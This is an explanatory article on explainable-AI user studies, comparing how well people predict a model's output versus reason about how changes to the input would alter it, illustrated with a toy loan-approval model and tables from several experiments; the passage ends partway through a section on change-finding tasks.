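# Why people find counterfactual reasoning about a machine-learning model harder than predicting its output, and what user studies show

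## What are forward prediction and counterfactual reasoning about a model?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and that turns an input into an output. A bank's model might take in facts about a loan applicant and return "approve" or "refuse". Many models are too complicated for anyone to read, so researchers in explainable AI build summaries, called explanations, of how the output depends on the input. To test whether an explanation has taught people anything, researchers often give them a task about the model. In forward prediction, the person says what the model will output for a given input. In counterfactual reasoning, the person works out how the output would change if the input were different. Studies that gave the same people both tasks have usually found them less accurate at counterfactual reasoning, though not always slower.

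Suppose the bank's model uses an applicant's yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the current job. It multiplies income by 2, debt by −3 and years by 4, adds the results, and subtracts 62. It returns "approve" if the total is zero or more, and "refuse" otherwise. For an applicant who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has been in the job for two years, the total is 60 − 30 + 8 − 62 = −24, so the model returns "refuse".

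Write x for this applicant's attributes, f for the model and f(x) for its output. Forward prediction gives the person x and asks for f(x). Counterfactual reasoning comes in two forms:

- **What-if prediction.** Someone else changes the input to x′ and states the change, and the person estimates f(x′). If income rises to £36,000, the total climbs by 12 to −12, and the answer is still "refuse".
- **Change finding.** Nobody supplies x′. The person has to produce one for which f(x′) differs from f(x). An income of £42,000 would do it. So would a debt of £2,000, or eight years in the job, or an income of £36,000 together with a debt of £6,000.

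Forward prediction takes one pass through the model. What-if prediction takes either a second pass with the new values or some way of updating the first, and the old output alone is not enough for an update. The model outputs "refuse" whether the total is −24 or −1, so a person who knows only that the model refused the applicant cannot tell whether another £6,000 of income will change the decision. That depends on how far x lies from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one output to another (here, those where the total reaches zero). Change finding also requires some sense of that distance, and the person must choose an attribute, a direction and an amount. It has many right answers, whereas the other tasks have one.

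### Where the tasks come from

Both tasks go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers tended to declare a kind of model interpretable without testing it, on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted evidence, and they sorted the ways of getting it by how much effort each takes. The most direct is to watch experts use an explanation in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. The easiest involves no people, only a stand-in measure such as the size of a decision tree. In between are experiments in which ordinary people do simplified tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested two such tasks, which they called forward simulation and counterfactual simulation.

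In forward prediction, people see an explanation and an input and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If a bank's model would refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it, "refuse" is the right answer, because the task tests knowledge of the model, not of lending. In the counterfactual task, called change finding, people see an explanation, an input and an output, and must say what would have to change for the model to return a desired output instead.

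Such tasks are appealing because they test understanding by performance. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) argue that someone who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs has shown that they understand why it produces its outputs. Asking people to rate an explanation would be easier, but in their experiment Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers.

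A person can pass these tasks by multiplying and adding as instructed, without understanding how the model works as a whole. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, therefore treat the tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable. They also give an example in which both tasks are useful. A defence lawyer whose client has received a score from a risk-assessment model may want to check that the score follows from the client's data, which is forward prediction, and then argue about how much the score would change if a few facts were slightly different, which is what-if prediction.

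### Weights, rules and surrogates

The information people see during these tasks varies. *Weights* are numbers that show how strongly, and in which direction, each attribute pushes the decision, such as the 2, −3 and 4 in the bank's model. *Rules* are if-then conditions. For the bank, a one-line rule could be "if income is at least £42,000, approve; otherwise refuse". Rules may be arranged as a decision tree, which is a chart of questions that branch until they reach an output, or as a decision set, which is a list of cases, each with its own output.

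The toy bank's weights are the model, so they explain it completely. The rule is only an approximation. It matches the model on the applicant above, but it gives "approve" for someone who earns £42,000, owes £20,000 and has two years in the job, while the model's total for that person is −30. A simple model that stands in for a more complex one is a *surrogate*, and its *fidelity* is how often its predictions agree with those of the model it explains.

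When the model is a neural network, the weights in a linear explanation are also a surrogate. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six attributes each, and explained them with a linear formula, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. They chose test cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, and counted the network's output as the correct answer. A participant who applied the explanation perfectly in forward prediction would still have been marked wrong on about 10% of cases.

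Those explanations were *global*, meaning that one formula or one tree covered every input. A *local* explanation covers a single input and others close to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the difference with an astronomer who wants to know which general features govern galaxy formation, and a bank customer who wants to know why one application was rejected. LIME, a widely used local method, runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits weights to the results. Anchor uses a similar method to produce rules, which give conditions under which the model will very probably keep its output. Slack and colleagues define local understanding as understanding the model's output for one input and for small deviations from it, so under their definition a what-if question about a small change tests local understanding directly.

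### One name for several tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of counterfactual simulation includes "related variants", and later researchers have used such variants. Hase and Bansal kept the name but reversed the direction of the task. Their participants saw a film review or a census record, the model's output for it, and an edited version, and had to predict the output for the edited version. They chose this design because having people invent their own edits is harder to do at scale. Slack and colleagues asked the same kind of question. After a participant had run a model on, say, a = −85 and b = −17, the next screen showed the words "Imagine that you used these inputs" with a changed to −89, and the participant had to give the new answer.

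Researchers have also applied this version to language models that answer questions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the counterfactual input pairs the original passage with a new question, and the predictor must give the model's answer. Replacing the question is a larger change than slightly adjusting one attribute, and there may be many possible outputs.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave participants a decision set describing an imaginary alien's food preferences, along with some observations and a recommended meal. The counterfactual question changed one observation and asked whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change. If a model has only two outputs and a person knows the original one, asking whether the output changes is equivalent to asking for the new output. But participants weren't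 told whether the meal suited the alien before the change, so they had to work out both the original case and the altered one. What-if prediction includes both kinds of question because the experimenter supplies the change in each.

Other studies stayed closer to the original. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people sliders and told them to flip the network's output by changing one attribute as little as possible. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) used a multiple-choice questionnaire about a network that labels short sequences of student actions. Participants picked the one edit that would change the label, from options such as "remove v19 at action 4". With a list to choose from, people don't have to come up with possible edits themselves, but they still have to check each one.

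*Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) restates Doshi-Velez and Kim's task as identifying what must change in an explanation to correct it, rather than what must change in the model's input. Comparing "counterfactual accuracy" across papers therefore requires checking what participants did in each study.

### The refused applicant's question

Change finding is most useful to the people affected by a decision. *CARE* (2021), a paper on generating advice for them, phrases a loan applicant's question as "What do I need to change for the bank to approve my loan?" *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of such methods, gives the example of Alice, who has been refused a mortgage. Telling her that her credit score was too low would explain the refusal but not give her something to act on, as telling her that another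 $10,000 of income would have been enough does.

The applicant faces two difficulties that the notation leaves out. The advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when she reapplies, and some changes that would flip the output are impossible to make. *CARE* gives the example of moving from a bachelor's degree to a master's without getting any older. In the toy bank, eight years in the job satisfies the formula, but the applicant has two and cannot gain six more by next month.

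A *counterfactual explanation* gives a person a change to the input that would alter the model's output, so they don't have to search for one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they think several different changes may often be more helpful than the smallest one alone. They wanted these explanations to help the people affected understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time.

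A counterfactual statement about a model describes the model and makes no claim about causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues mention the belief that Capricorns are more trustworthy. If a model scored loan applicants that way, a birth date under another sign would lower a Capricorn's score, even if star signs had no effect on whether people repay loans. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes counterfactual explanations as always truthful to the model because they use its actual outputs, unlike methods that approximate the decision boundary.

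A counterfactual explanation is information given to a person, and it is easy to confuse with the counterfactual tasks the person performs, what-if prediction and change finding. An applicant who reads that an income of £42,000 would have been enough already has one answer to the change-finding question, so repeating it shows only that the applicant has read the explanation. To find out whether the applicant learned anything more, a study has to ask other questions, such as what the model would decide if the income were £36,000 and the debt were smaller. Forward prediction has the same problem. LIME displays the predicted output for the input it explains, so Hase and Bansal tested forward prediction on inputs that the explanations had not covered.

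### Chance level

A score on any of these tasks should be compared with the *chance level*, the score a person would get by guessing. In forward prediction with two equally common outputs, it is 50%. In what-if prediction, a person could also answer without reasoning about the model, by always assuming that the change makes no difference. This would score 90% if nine in ten changes did not affect the output. Slack and colleagues therefore chose inputs so that half of the changes flipped the output, which meant that guessing and assuming no change both scored 50%. Hase and Bansal did the same, and also balanced cases where the model was right and wrong, so that nobody could succeed by giving the true answer instead of the model's.

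Two tasks in one study can have different chance levels. In the study by Lage and colleagues, the counterfactual question had two possible answers, each correct half the time, so a blind guess had a 50% chance of being right. For the simulation question, participants ticked food categories from a set of boxes, so a blind guess was much less likely to be right.

The chance level for change finding can be hard to state. In a multiple-choice version with one correct option among k, it is 1/k. With sliders, it depends on their ranges and on the case. Suppose the toy bank's sliders run from 0 to £100,000 for income, 0 to £50,000 for debt and 0 to 40 years for the job, and a guesser picks one slider at random and moves it to a random position. For the applicant above, this flips the refusal about 47% of the time. For an otherwise identical applicant who owes £30,000, it works about 25% of the time.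 Bin Rawshan and colleagues mark 50% as random performance on their forward task but give no matching figure beside their change-finding results, so subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't show how much harder change finding is.

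## Is it harder to say what a given change to the input will do?

Predicting the effect of a given change is harder in most comparisons, but by very different amounts, and for some models there is no difference. Three studies gave the same people forward-prediction and what-if questions about a model. Lage and colleagues found that people answered the what-if questions more slowly and less accurately. Slack and colleagues found that people answered them faster, and less accurately only when the model was a neural network. Hase and Bansal measured a difference of almost seven percentage points, but their study was too small to distinguish it from chance. When they learned of the change, participants in the first study had the model's rules in front of them, those in the second had their own finished calculation, and those in the third had only examples of the model's behaviour.

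### People who can see the rules

Lage and colleagues told their participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens. The system recommended meals for the aliens in three experiments and medicines for their symptoms in three others. Using aliens kept participants' prior knowledge from affecting the results. Each question was about a different alien, so that participants would not carry over what they had learned from the last one. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand. One line of a sample set assigns dairy or vegetables to an alien that is calm, or that is grumpy when it rains. A list beside the rules showed the ingredients in each food group.

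Every question gave three observations about the alien, and participants needed all three to answer it. In the forward-prediction question, they ticked the kinds of food that would satisfy the alien. In what Lage and colleagues call the verification question, they saw a proposed meal and said whether it would satisfy the alien. The what-if question asked whether changing one observation would alter the alien's satisfaction. The change always made a different line of the rules apply, so participants had to find and read that line to answer correctly.

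Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned 150 to each experiment, but analysed the answers of only 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, which came in sets of three with one question of each kind. Participants had two attempts to get a whole set right. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised accuracy overall. It may also have narrowed the gap between what-if questions and the other kinds, because anyone who could not answer a what-if question at all was unlikely to pass the practice.

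The researchers asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They used regressions to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the rules, which differed in length, in the number of newly defined concepts, or in how often a condition recurred. The regression for accuracy uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Someone who is right nine times in ten has odds of 9. An odds ratio of 0.5 would halve that to 4.5, or about 82% right.

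The table below compares the what-if question with each of the other two. The odds ratios are the exponentials of the published coefficients, and the last two columns come from subtracting the verification coefficient from the what-if one. Times cover correct answers only, and participants rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Experiment | Extra seconds, against forward prediction | Odds ratio, against forward prediction | Extra rated difficulty, against forward prediction | Extra seconds, against verification | Odds ratio, against verification |
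|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of rules, medicine | 21.0 | 0.24 | 1.01 | 10.5 | 0.10 |
| Length of rules, food | 13.7 | 0.18 | 1.04 | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| New concepts, medicine | 8.6 | 0.69 | 0.29 | −7.7 | 0.36 |
| New concepts, food | 19.9 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 4.5 | 0.27 |
| Repeated conditions, medicine | 20.3 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 7.3 | 0.30 |
| Repeated conditions, food | 16.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.42 |

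In all six experiments, participants took longer over what-if questions than over forward prediction, got more of them wrong and rated them harder. What-if questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, whereas lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9 seconds. The odds ratios imply that someone who would answer 90% of forward-prediction questions correctly would answer between 62% and 86% of what-if questions correctly. None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

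The difference was smallest in the medicine experiment on new concepts, where neither the extra time nor the loss of accuracy is significant once Lage and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran. Their text and tables are inconsistent about which experiment this was. They write that the time difference fell short of significance in the *food* experiment on new concepts, but the table lists a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹² for that experiment and 0.03 for the medicine one. The same reversal occurs elsewhere. For example, they write that longer rules slowed people significantly only in the food domain, but the table shows this effect only in the medicine domain. The most likely explanation is that the two labels are swapped throughout either the text or the tables. This doesn't affect the main result, since five of the six time differences are significant under either labelling.

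Forward prediction is an awkward comparison for the what-if question, because people answered it with tick-boxes, which gave it a lower chance level. Verification takes a yes or no answer, as the what-if question does. In every experiment, accuracy on the what-if question was further below verification than below forward prediction. The difference in time was smaller with verification, and in the medicine experiment on new concepts people answered the what-if question almost eight seconds faster than the verification question.

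Lage and colleagues did not directly test the difference between what-if and verification questions. The standard errors implied by their p-values suggest that all six differences in accuracy are too large to attribute to chance, but the differences in time are clear only in the two experiments on rule length. So the evidence that what-if questions take longer is weaker than the evidence that people get more of them wrong.

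Lage and colleagues think participants probably began both yes-or-no questions, verification and counterfactual, by working out what the rules would recommend. But if people had answered the counterfactual question simply by verifying twice, once before the change and once after, with independent errors, their odds of answering correctly would have been at least half their odds on the verification question. In all six experiments, the odds were less than half.

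### People who have already run the model

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, participants were asked the what-if question without being given the answer for the original case. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study had a better starting point, because the calculation they had just done for the original input stayed on the screen.

The study recruited 1,000 participants through Prolific, another recruitment site. Each worked with three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The tree was an ordinary branching diagram. A logistic regression is a weighted sum, like the toy bank's model, followed by a formula that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Participants filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results, and answered "yes" if the final number was at least 0.5. The neural network's worksheet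 was similar but much longer, and used the results of one set of sums as inputs to the next. The inputs were numbers named only a, b and so on, so participants could not use general knowledge to guess the answers.

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Random guessing would have scored 50% on either question.

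| Model | Forward prediction correct | What-if prediction correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77.1%) | 719 (77.3%) | 594 (63.9%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (63.7%) | 579 (62.3%) | 425 (45.7%) |
| Neural network | 556 (59.8%) | 499 (53.7%) | 337 (36.2%) |

There is no gap for the tree, and the gap for the logistic regression is 13 people out of 930. Neither result is surprising given how the models work. With a tree, a participant follows the changed input down the diagram and has nothing to recalculate. In a logistic regression, changing one input changes the total by the size of the change times that input's weight, so a participant who can see the old total needs one multiplication and one addition.

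A neural network can require much more work. In the question that changes a from −85 to −89, a feeds into three subtotals, which feed into three more. The change raises the first subtotal by 9.68 and the second by 0.84. The third stays negative, so it still counts as zero. The next three subtotals also counted as zero, and the change pushes two of them further below zero and leaves the other where it was, so the answer is still "no". Someone who notices this pattern can answer without redoing the whole worksheet. Slack and colleagues deliberately left blank fields off the what-if screen, which matters most for the neural network because anyone who misses the pattern sees a page of old numbers and has nowhere to enter new ones.

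Slack and colleagues conclude that people could work out the networks' output but could not say what a small change to the input would do. The second claim rests on a p-value of 0.78, which means that the what-if score was not reliably above chance. The researchers multiplied every p-value by 28 because they had considered 28 tests, and before that correction this one was about 0.03. People scored close to chance, but the data do not show that they did no better than chance.

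A more direct test compares each person's two answers. On the neural network, 219 people got only the forward question right and 162 got only the what-if question right. If the two questions were equally hard, an imbalance that large would occur about four times in a thousand. Slack and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it follows from their counts and supports a small but real gap of six percentage points. For the tree, the two numbers are 123 and 125.

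Some of the wrong what-if answers must have come from people who had already misjudged the network's original output. Of those 374 people, 43% got the what-if question right, compared with 61% of the 556 who had judged the output correctly. But even that 61% is lower than the equivalent figures for the other models, which were 72% for logistic regression and 83% for the tree. Evidently, many people could work through the network's worksheet but still couldn't tell what would happen if one of the numbers changed.

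Slack and colleagues found a significant difference between the logistic regression and the neural network on the what-if task, where their scores were almost nine points apart. They found no reliable difference on forward prediction, where the scores were within four points of each other, and suggest that this may be because the worksheets were so alike.

Participants spent much less time on the what-if question than on forward prediction for all three models, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues found. Slack and colleagues take this as evidence that people reasoned about the change itself rather than running the whole model again. That is plausible for the tree and the logistic regression, where accuracy held up. For the neural network, it is just as likely that some people gave up and guessed, because the first question had taken over 30 minutes in some cases and the second offered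 no space to work in. Speed is therefore a poor guide to how hard people find what-if questions, unless the study also shows how much of the work they had done beforehand and how much they could redo.

### People who see only what the model does

Most people who deal with a machine-learning model see only some of its decisions, perhaps with explanations, and have neither its rules nor a worksheet. Hase and Bansal tested this situation with two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten returned for a second session with different data and a different kind of explanation. After exclusions, the study had 39 sessions and 2,166 answers.

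In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, put them away, and predicted the outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Participants didn't have to study examples before the what-if test, because they could see the original input and the model's output beside the edited version. They answered each question first without an explanation, and then with an explanation of the original output beside it. Since the inputs were the same in both rounds, any consistent improvement should come from the explanations.

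Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights and Anchor gave rules. The prototype method showed a known example that the model treated as similar to the input, and listed the features that mattered most to the match. The decision-boundary method, a kind of counterfactual explanation, showed a series of edits leading to an input with a different output. The composite combined all four. The table gives average accuracy before explanations and the change after each kind, in percentage points with 95% margins.

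| | Forward prediction | What-if prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 69.7 ± 6.2 | 63.1 ± 7.9 |
| Change with LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Change with Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Change with prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Change with decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Change with composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

This study does not establish a gap. Before explanations, people scored 6.6 points lower on what-if prediction, but the margins of error on the two averages overlap widely. Hase and Bansal did not test the difference. If the averages were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points either way, but this is only a rough guide because the same people took both tests. The result is compatible with no gap and with one as large as Slack and colleagues found for neural networks.

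After people have seen explanations, it is unclear even which task is harder. Averaged across the five methods, explanations added about six points to what-if prediction and almost nothing to forward prediction, which would bring the two scores level. With the prototype method, people would end up roughly five points better at what-if prediction. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input in question. People could do this in the what-if test, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned, which some complained was difficult.

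Of the ten changes in the table, only the prototype method's effect on what-if prediction is significant at the 5% level. If none of the methods had a real effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still reach that level about 40% of the time. Hase and Bansal also grouped the results by type of data, combining the two tests. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points, the only clear improvement among those ten comparisons. They advise caution about all of these results because the margins of error are wide.

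Explanations can be of little help with a what-if question, as one film review from the study shows. The original sentence described a "bittersweet" film, "rich with human events", and the model labelled it positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing explanations.

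Anchor and LIME both explained the model's prediction for the original sentence, but the question was about an edited version. Anchor's rule was that the model would call a review like this one positive if it contained the word "bittersweet". The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and didn't show what the model would predict instead. LIME included all three of the edited words, but gave them weights so small that changing them seemed unlikely to matter.

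The edited sentence also makes little sense, which may have made the task harder. Hase and Bansal's program swapped words for others with similar statistical profiles, and they acknowledge that no real reviewer would write some of the results. They kept these sentences because a model will return some output for any input, and they wanted to test whether people understood that behaviour too.

### Whether people notice the difficulty

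Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments noticed that what-if questions were harder, rating them 0.3 to 1.0 points more difficult than forward prediction on the five-point scale. The difference was significant in all six experiments. Participants gave these ratings before learning whether their answers were right. Lage and colleagues point out that the ratings may partly reflect time, because people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner. But time can't be the whole reason, because in the medicine experiment on new concepts, people rated what-if questions harder than verification questions even though they answered the what-if questions faster.

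Hase and Bansal instead asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings showed no clear link with correct answers to the what-if questions. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For the census records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3.

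These ranges rule out a large effect of a one-point increase, but not a small one. Hase and Bansal also adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others. For the film reviews, this gave a range of −3.9 to +12.2 points for an increase of one standard deviation, so the relationship could be fairly strong. They say they have not shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

The average ratings for each method don't match performance well either. On the census records, the prototype method had the lowest average rating of the five, 4.2, although it was the only method with a clear improvement in what-if prediction when Hase and Bansal pooled the two kinds of data. The composite was among the highest rated for both kinds of data, at 4.5 and 5.1, but its improvements were not reliably different from zero. LIME was the exception on the census records, where it had both the highest rating,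 5.4, and a clear improvement.

The two studies are compatible because participants judged different things in each. A person may be able to tell that a question is difficult but not whether the explanation beside it has helped.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image disappears

In two further studies, which used images, the drop from predicting the model's output to predicting the effect of a change to the input was much larger. Different people did each task, but the research groups overlapped and the second study reused some of the first one's materials.

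Both concerned the inner workings of Inception V1, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. The network contains thousands of small components called units. Each unit computes a number from the image, called its activation, which may be high for images with stripes or dogs' faces, for example. Researchers often try to discover what a unit detects by generating a *feature visualisation*. A computer starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until the unit's activation is as high as possible. Advocates argue that this image isolates the features that cause the activation, whereas a photograph of a dog's face also contains ears, fur and a background that may be irrelevant.

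In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether reference images help people with a form of forward prediction. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that gave a unit a very high activation and nine that gave it a very low one, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with CNNs did this for 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were feature visualisations and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs. Without references, they were close to the chance level of 50%.

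A second experiment, with 13 laypeople among its 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With the same number of reference images as before, accuracy was 72% for feature visualisations and 91% for photographs.

The second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), turned this into a what-if task. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, covering a different part of each with a plain square. They put one square where it would reduce the unit's activation the most and the other where it would reduce it the least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. If a unit detects dogs' heads, for example, covering the head should reduce its activation more than covering the grass. This task differs slightly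 from the other what-if questions because participants compared two changes and did not have to say what either would do to the original output.

Zimmermann and colleagues analysed answers from 250 people on Mechanical Turk, 50 in each of five conditions. Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with feature visualisations. Accuracy was also 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualisations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers, who fully understood the task and had every reason to try hard, also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the participants.

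At baseline, people who knew nothing about the unit still scored 60%, which is better than chance. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple strategies that might explain this. Always choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object was less hidden gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer patch, such as an area of blue sky. An accuracy of 67% therefore reflects very little knowledge of the unit itself.

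References improved accuracy much more in forward prediction than in the what-if task. They raised it from near 50% to 82% or 92% in the first forward-prediction experiment, but from 60% to 67% at best in the what-if task. People seem to have learned from the references what kind of image activates a unit, but not much about which part of the image is responsible. For example, a set of dog photographs is enough to choose a dog over a car, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the unit's activation depends on the dog's eyes or its legs.

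Some of this difference comes from how the studies were designed, not from asking about a change. Borowski and colleagues paired a photograph that activated the unit strongly with one that hardly activated it at all. Zimmermann and colleagues used two copies of the same photograph, which are bound to be more alike. They also left out the low-activation references, which had helped people in the earlier study. Borowski and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, while Zimmermann and colleagues gave none during the main trials.

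The move from a laboratory to Mechanical Turk probably matters less, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the forward task online and again found photographs more useful than feature visualisations. That advantage disappeared in the what-if task.

The altered photographs were also less unusual as inputs for the network than Hase and Bansal's edited reviews may have been for their readers. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's top five predicted labels for each photograph before and after adding a square, and the two sets overlapped for about 98% of the images. The squares changed a particular unit's activation without making the photographs unrecognisable to the network.

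Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. When the effects were similar, people had to judge how much each part of the image mattered, just as someone assessing a change to the toy bank's applicant has to know how close the total is to zero. Participants did well on one unit that seemed to detect a yellow-and-black pattern, which was easy to spot in both the references and the test images, but on most units they were close to chance or just above it.

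## Is it harder to find a change that flips the decision?

Finding a change that flips the output seems considerably harder than predicting the output. In a study of wine, participants predicted a neural network's output correctly on 64% to 75% of trials, depending on which explanation they had and whether they could see it, but they changed the output on only 27% to 44%. In a study of restaurant recommendations, people answered 76% of forward-prediction questions correctly but only 53% of change-finding questions, which took them about twice as long. The drop from forward prediction to what-if prediction was smaller, at about six points on Slack and colleagues' neural network, and Hase and Bansal's study found no reliable drop. However, in a third change-finding study, where people rewrote hotel reviews to mislead a classifier, one explanation made people far better at changing the output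 but no better at predicting it.

### How large is the gap?

The wine scores come from Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who recruited 340 people through Prolific. Their networks sorted wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible, but participants saw the outputs only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder to answer from general knowledge. One group saw weights, another saw rules, and a third, hybrid group saw one or the other at random on each trial. Some people got three weights or a tree two levels deep, while others got six weights or a tree three levels deep. This difference in complexity had no significant effect on accuracy.

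Before the trials, participants answered questions about how to read the explanations, such as whether an explanation always matches the network (it doesn't) and whether a reader should start a decision tree from the bottom. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, based on this screening. The scores therefore come from people who had shown they understood the format, and a less selected group would probably have done worse on both tasks.

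Participants first did 40 forward-prediction trials, some with the explanation and some without, and learned the network's answer after each one. They then did 40 change-finding trials, half of them with the explanation. Each trial showed a case and the network's output for it, and the participant moved one slider "just enough" to reverse that output. The answer counted as correct if the network gave the other output for the altered case. Participants got no feedback on these trials, so they couldn't tell if they were repeating a mistake. Change finding always came second because Bin Rawshan and colleagues wanted people to know the model before they tried to alter its output. The practice should have helped, but people may also have been tired, since the whole session took 51 minutes on average.

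With the wines, the group that had weights predicted the output correctly on 72.3% of trials when no explanation was on the screen, but changed it on only 43.6%. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to their predictions. The group that had rules predicted the output correctly on 74.8% of trials when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it, but changed it on only 26.8%. The gap between predicting and changing the output was therefore about 29 points for weights and between 37 and 48 points for rules.

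With the mushrooms, people predicted the output correctly 78.7% of the time when looking at rules, 63.9% when remembering them, and 65.6% when looking at weights. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often they found a change that flipped the output. A computer simulation that Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to their participants' choices gives a rough estimate of how often they did. The simulation succeeded on 31% to 49% of the mushroom trials, depending on its strategy, and across all conditions it was typically within five or six percentage points of people's accuracy. If it was that close on the mushroom trials, people were again much worse at changing the output than at predicting it.

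Bin Rawshan and colleagues call counterfactual tasks "inherently harder", but they never test the difference between the tasks. They analysed each task with its own regression, so their p-values only compare explanations within a task. Still, the 29-point gap on the wine dataset is too large to be an accident of who took part. If the 340 people were divided evenly among the six combinations of dataset and explanation, each combination had about 57. Even if scores varied as much as possible, with each person getting all the questions of a given kind right or all of them wrong, the gap would be about three standard errors. It is less clear how much of the gap reflects difficulty, because the two tasks have different chance levels.

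A sizeable gap remains even when people can pick from a list of possible changes. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) used such lists in a study of group recommender systems, which combine several people's preferences into one suggestion. Participants read about five friends who have dinner together every month. Each friend has rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5, the group has already been to three of them, and the system recommends the next.

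The system followed one of three strategies, and each participant saw only one of them. The additive strategy picks the restaurant with the highest total rating. "Least misery" picks the one whose lowest rating is highest. Approval voting picks the one with the most ratings above 3. In every scenario, four friends had similar tastes and the fifth disagreed with them, so the strategies could easily pick different restaurants.

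Suppose two restaurants are left. The friends rate restaurant A 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1, and restaurant B 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The additive strategy picks A, by 18 points to 17. Approval voting also picks A, which has four ratings above 3 while B has two. Least misery picks B, because its lowest rating is 3 and A's is 1.

If the third friend raises B's rating from 3 to 5, B's total becomes 19 and the additive strategy switches to B. Approval voting still picks A, by four ratings to three. A participant shown several such changes has to work out which would alter the recommendation, and that depends on both the strategy and how close the runner-up is.

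Waterschoot and colleagues analysed answers from 271 people, after excluding 19 who failed attention checks. A third of the participants got no explanation of the recommendations, a third got a sentence, such as one saying that the restaurant had the highest total rating, and a third got the same sentence with a bar chart of the friends' ratings. Everyone trained on six scenarios. In each, they chose a restaurant, saw the system's recommendation and any explanation, and chose again.

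The test had six questions, two of each kind. In forward prediction, participants picked the restaurant the system would recommend for a new set of ratings. In change finding, they saw a new set of ratings and the system's recommendation, and picked the change that would alter that recommendation. In error detection, they said whether the system would really make a given recommendation. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average time per question.

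| Explanation | Forward prediction | Change finding | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73%, 52 s | 52%, 113 s | 82%, 37 s |
| Sentence | 81%, 59 s | 54%, 114 s | 91%, 39 s |
| Sentence and chart | 74%, 48 s | 53%, 112 s | 84%, 40 s |

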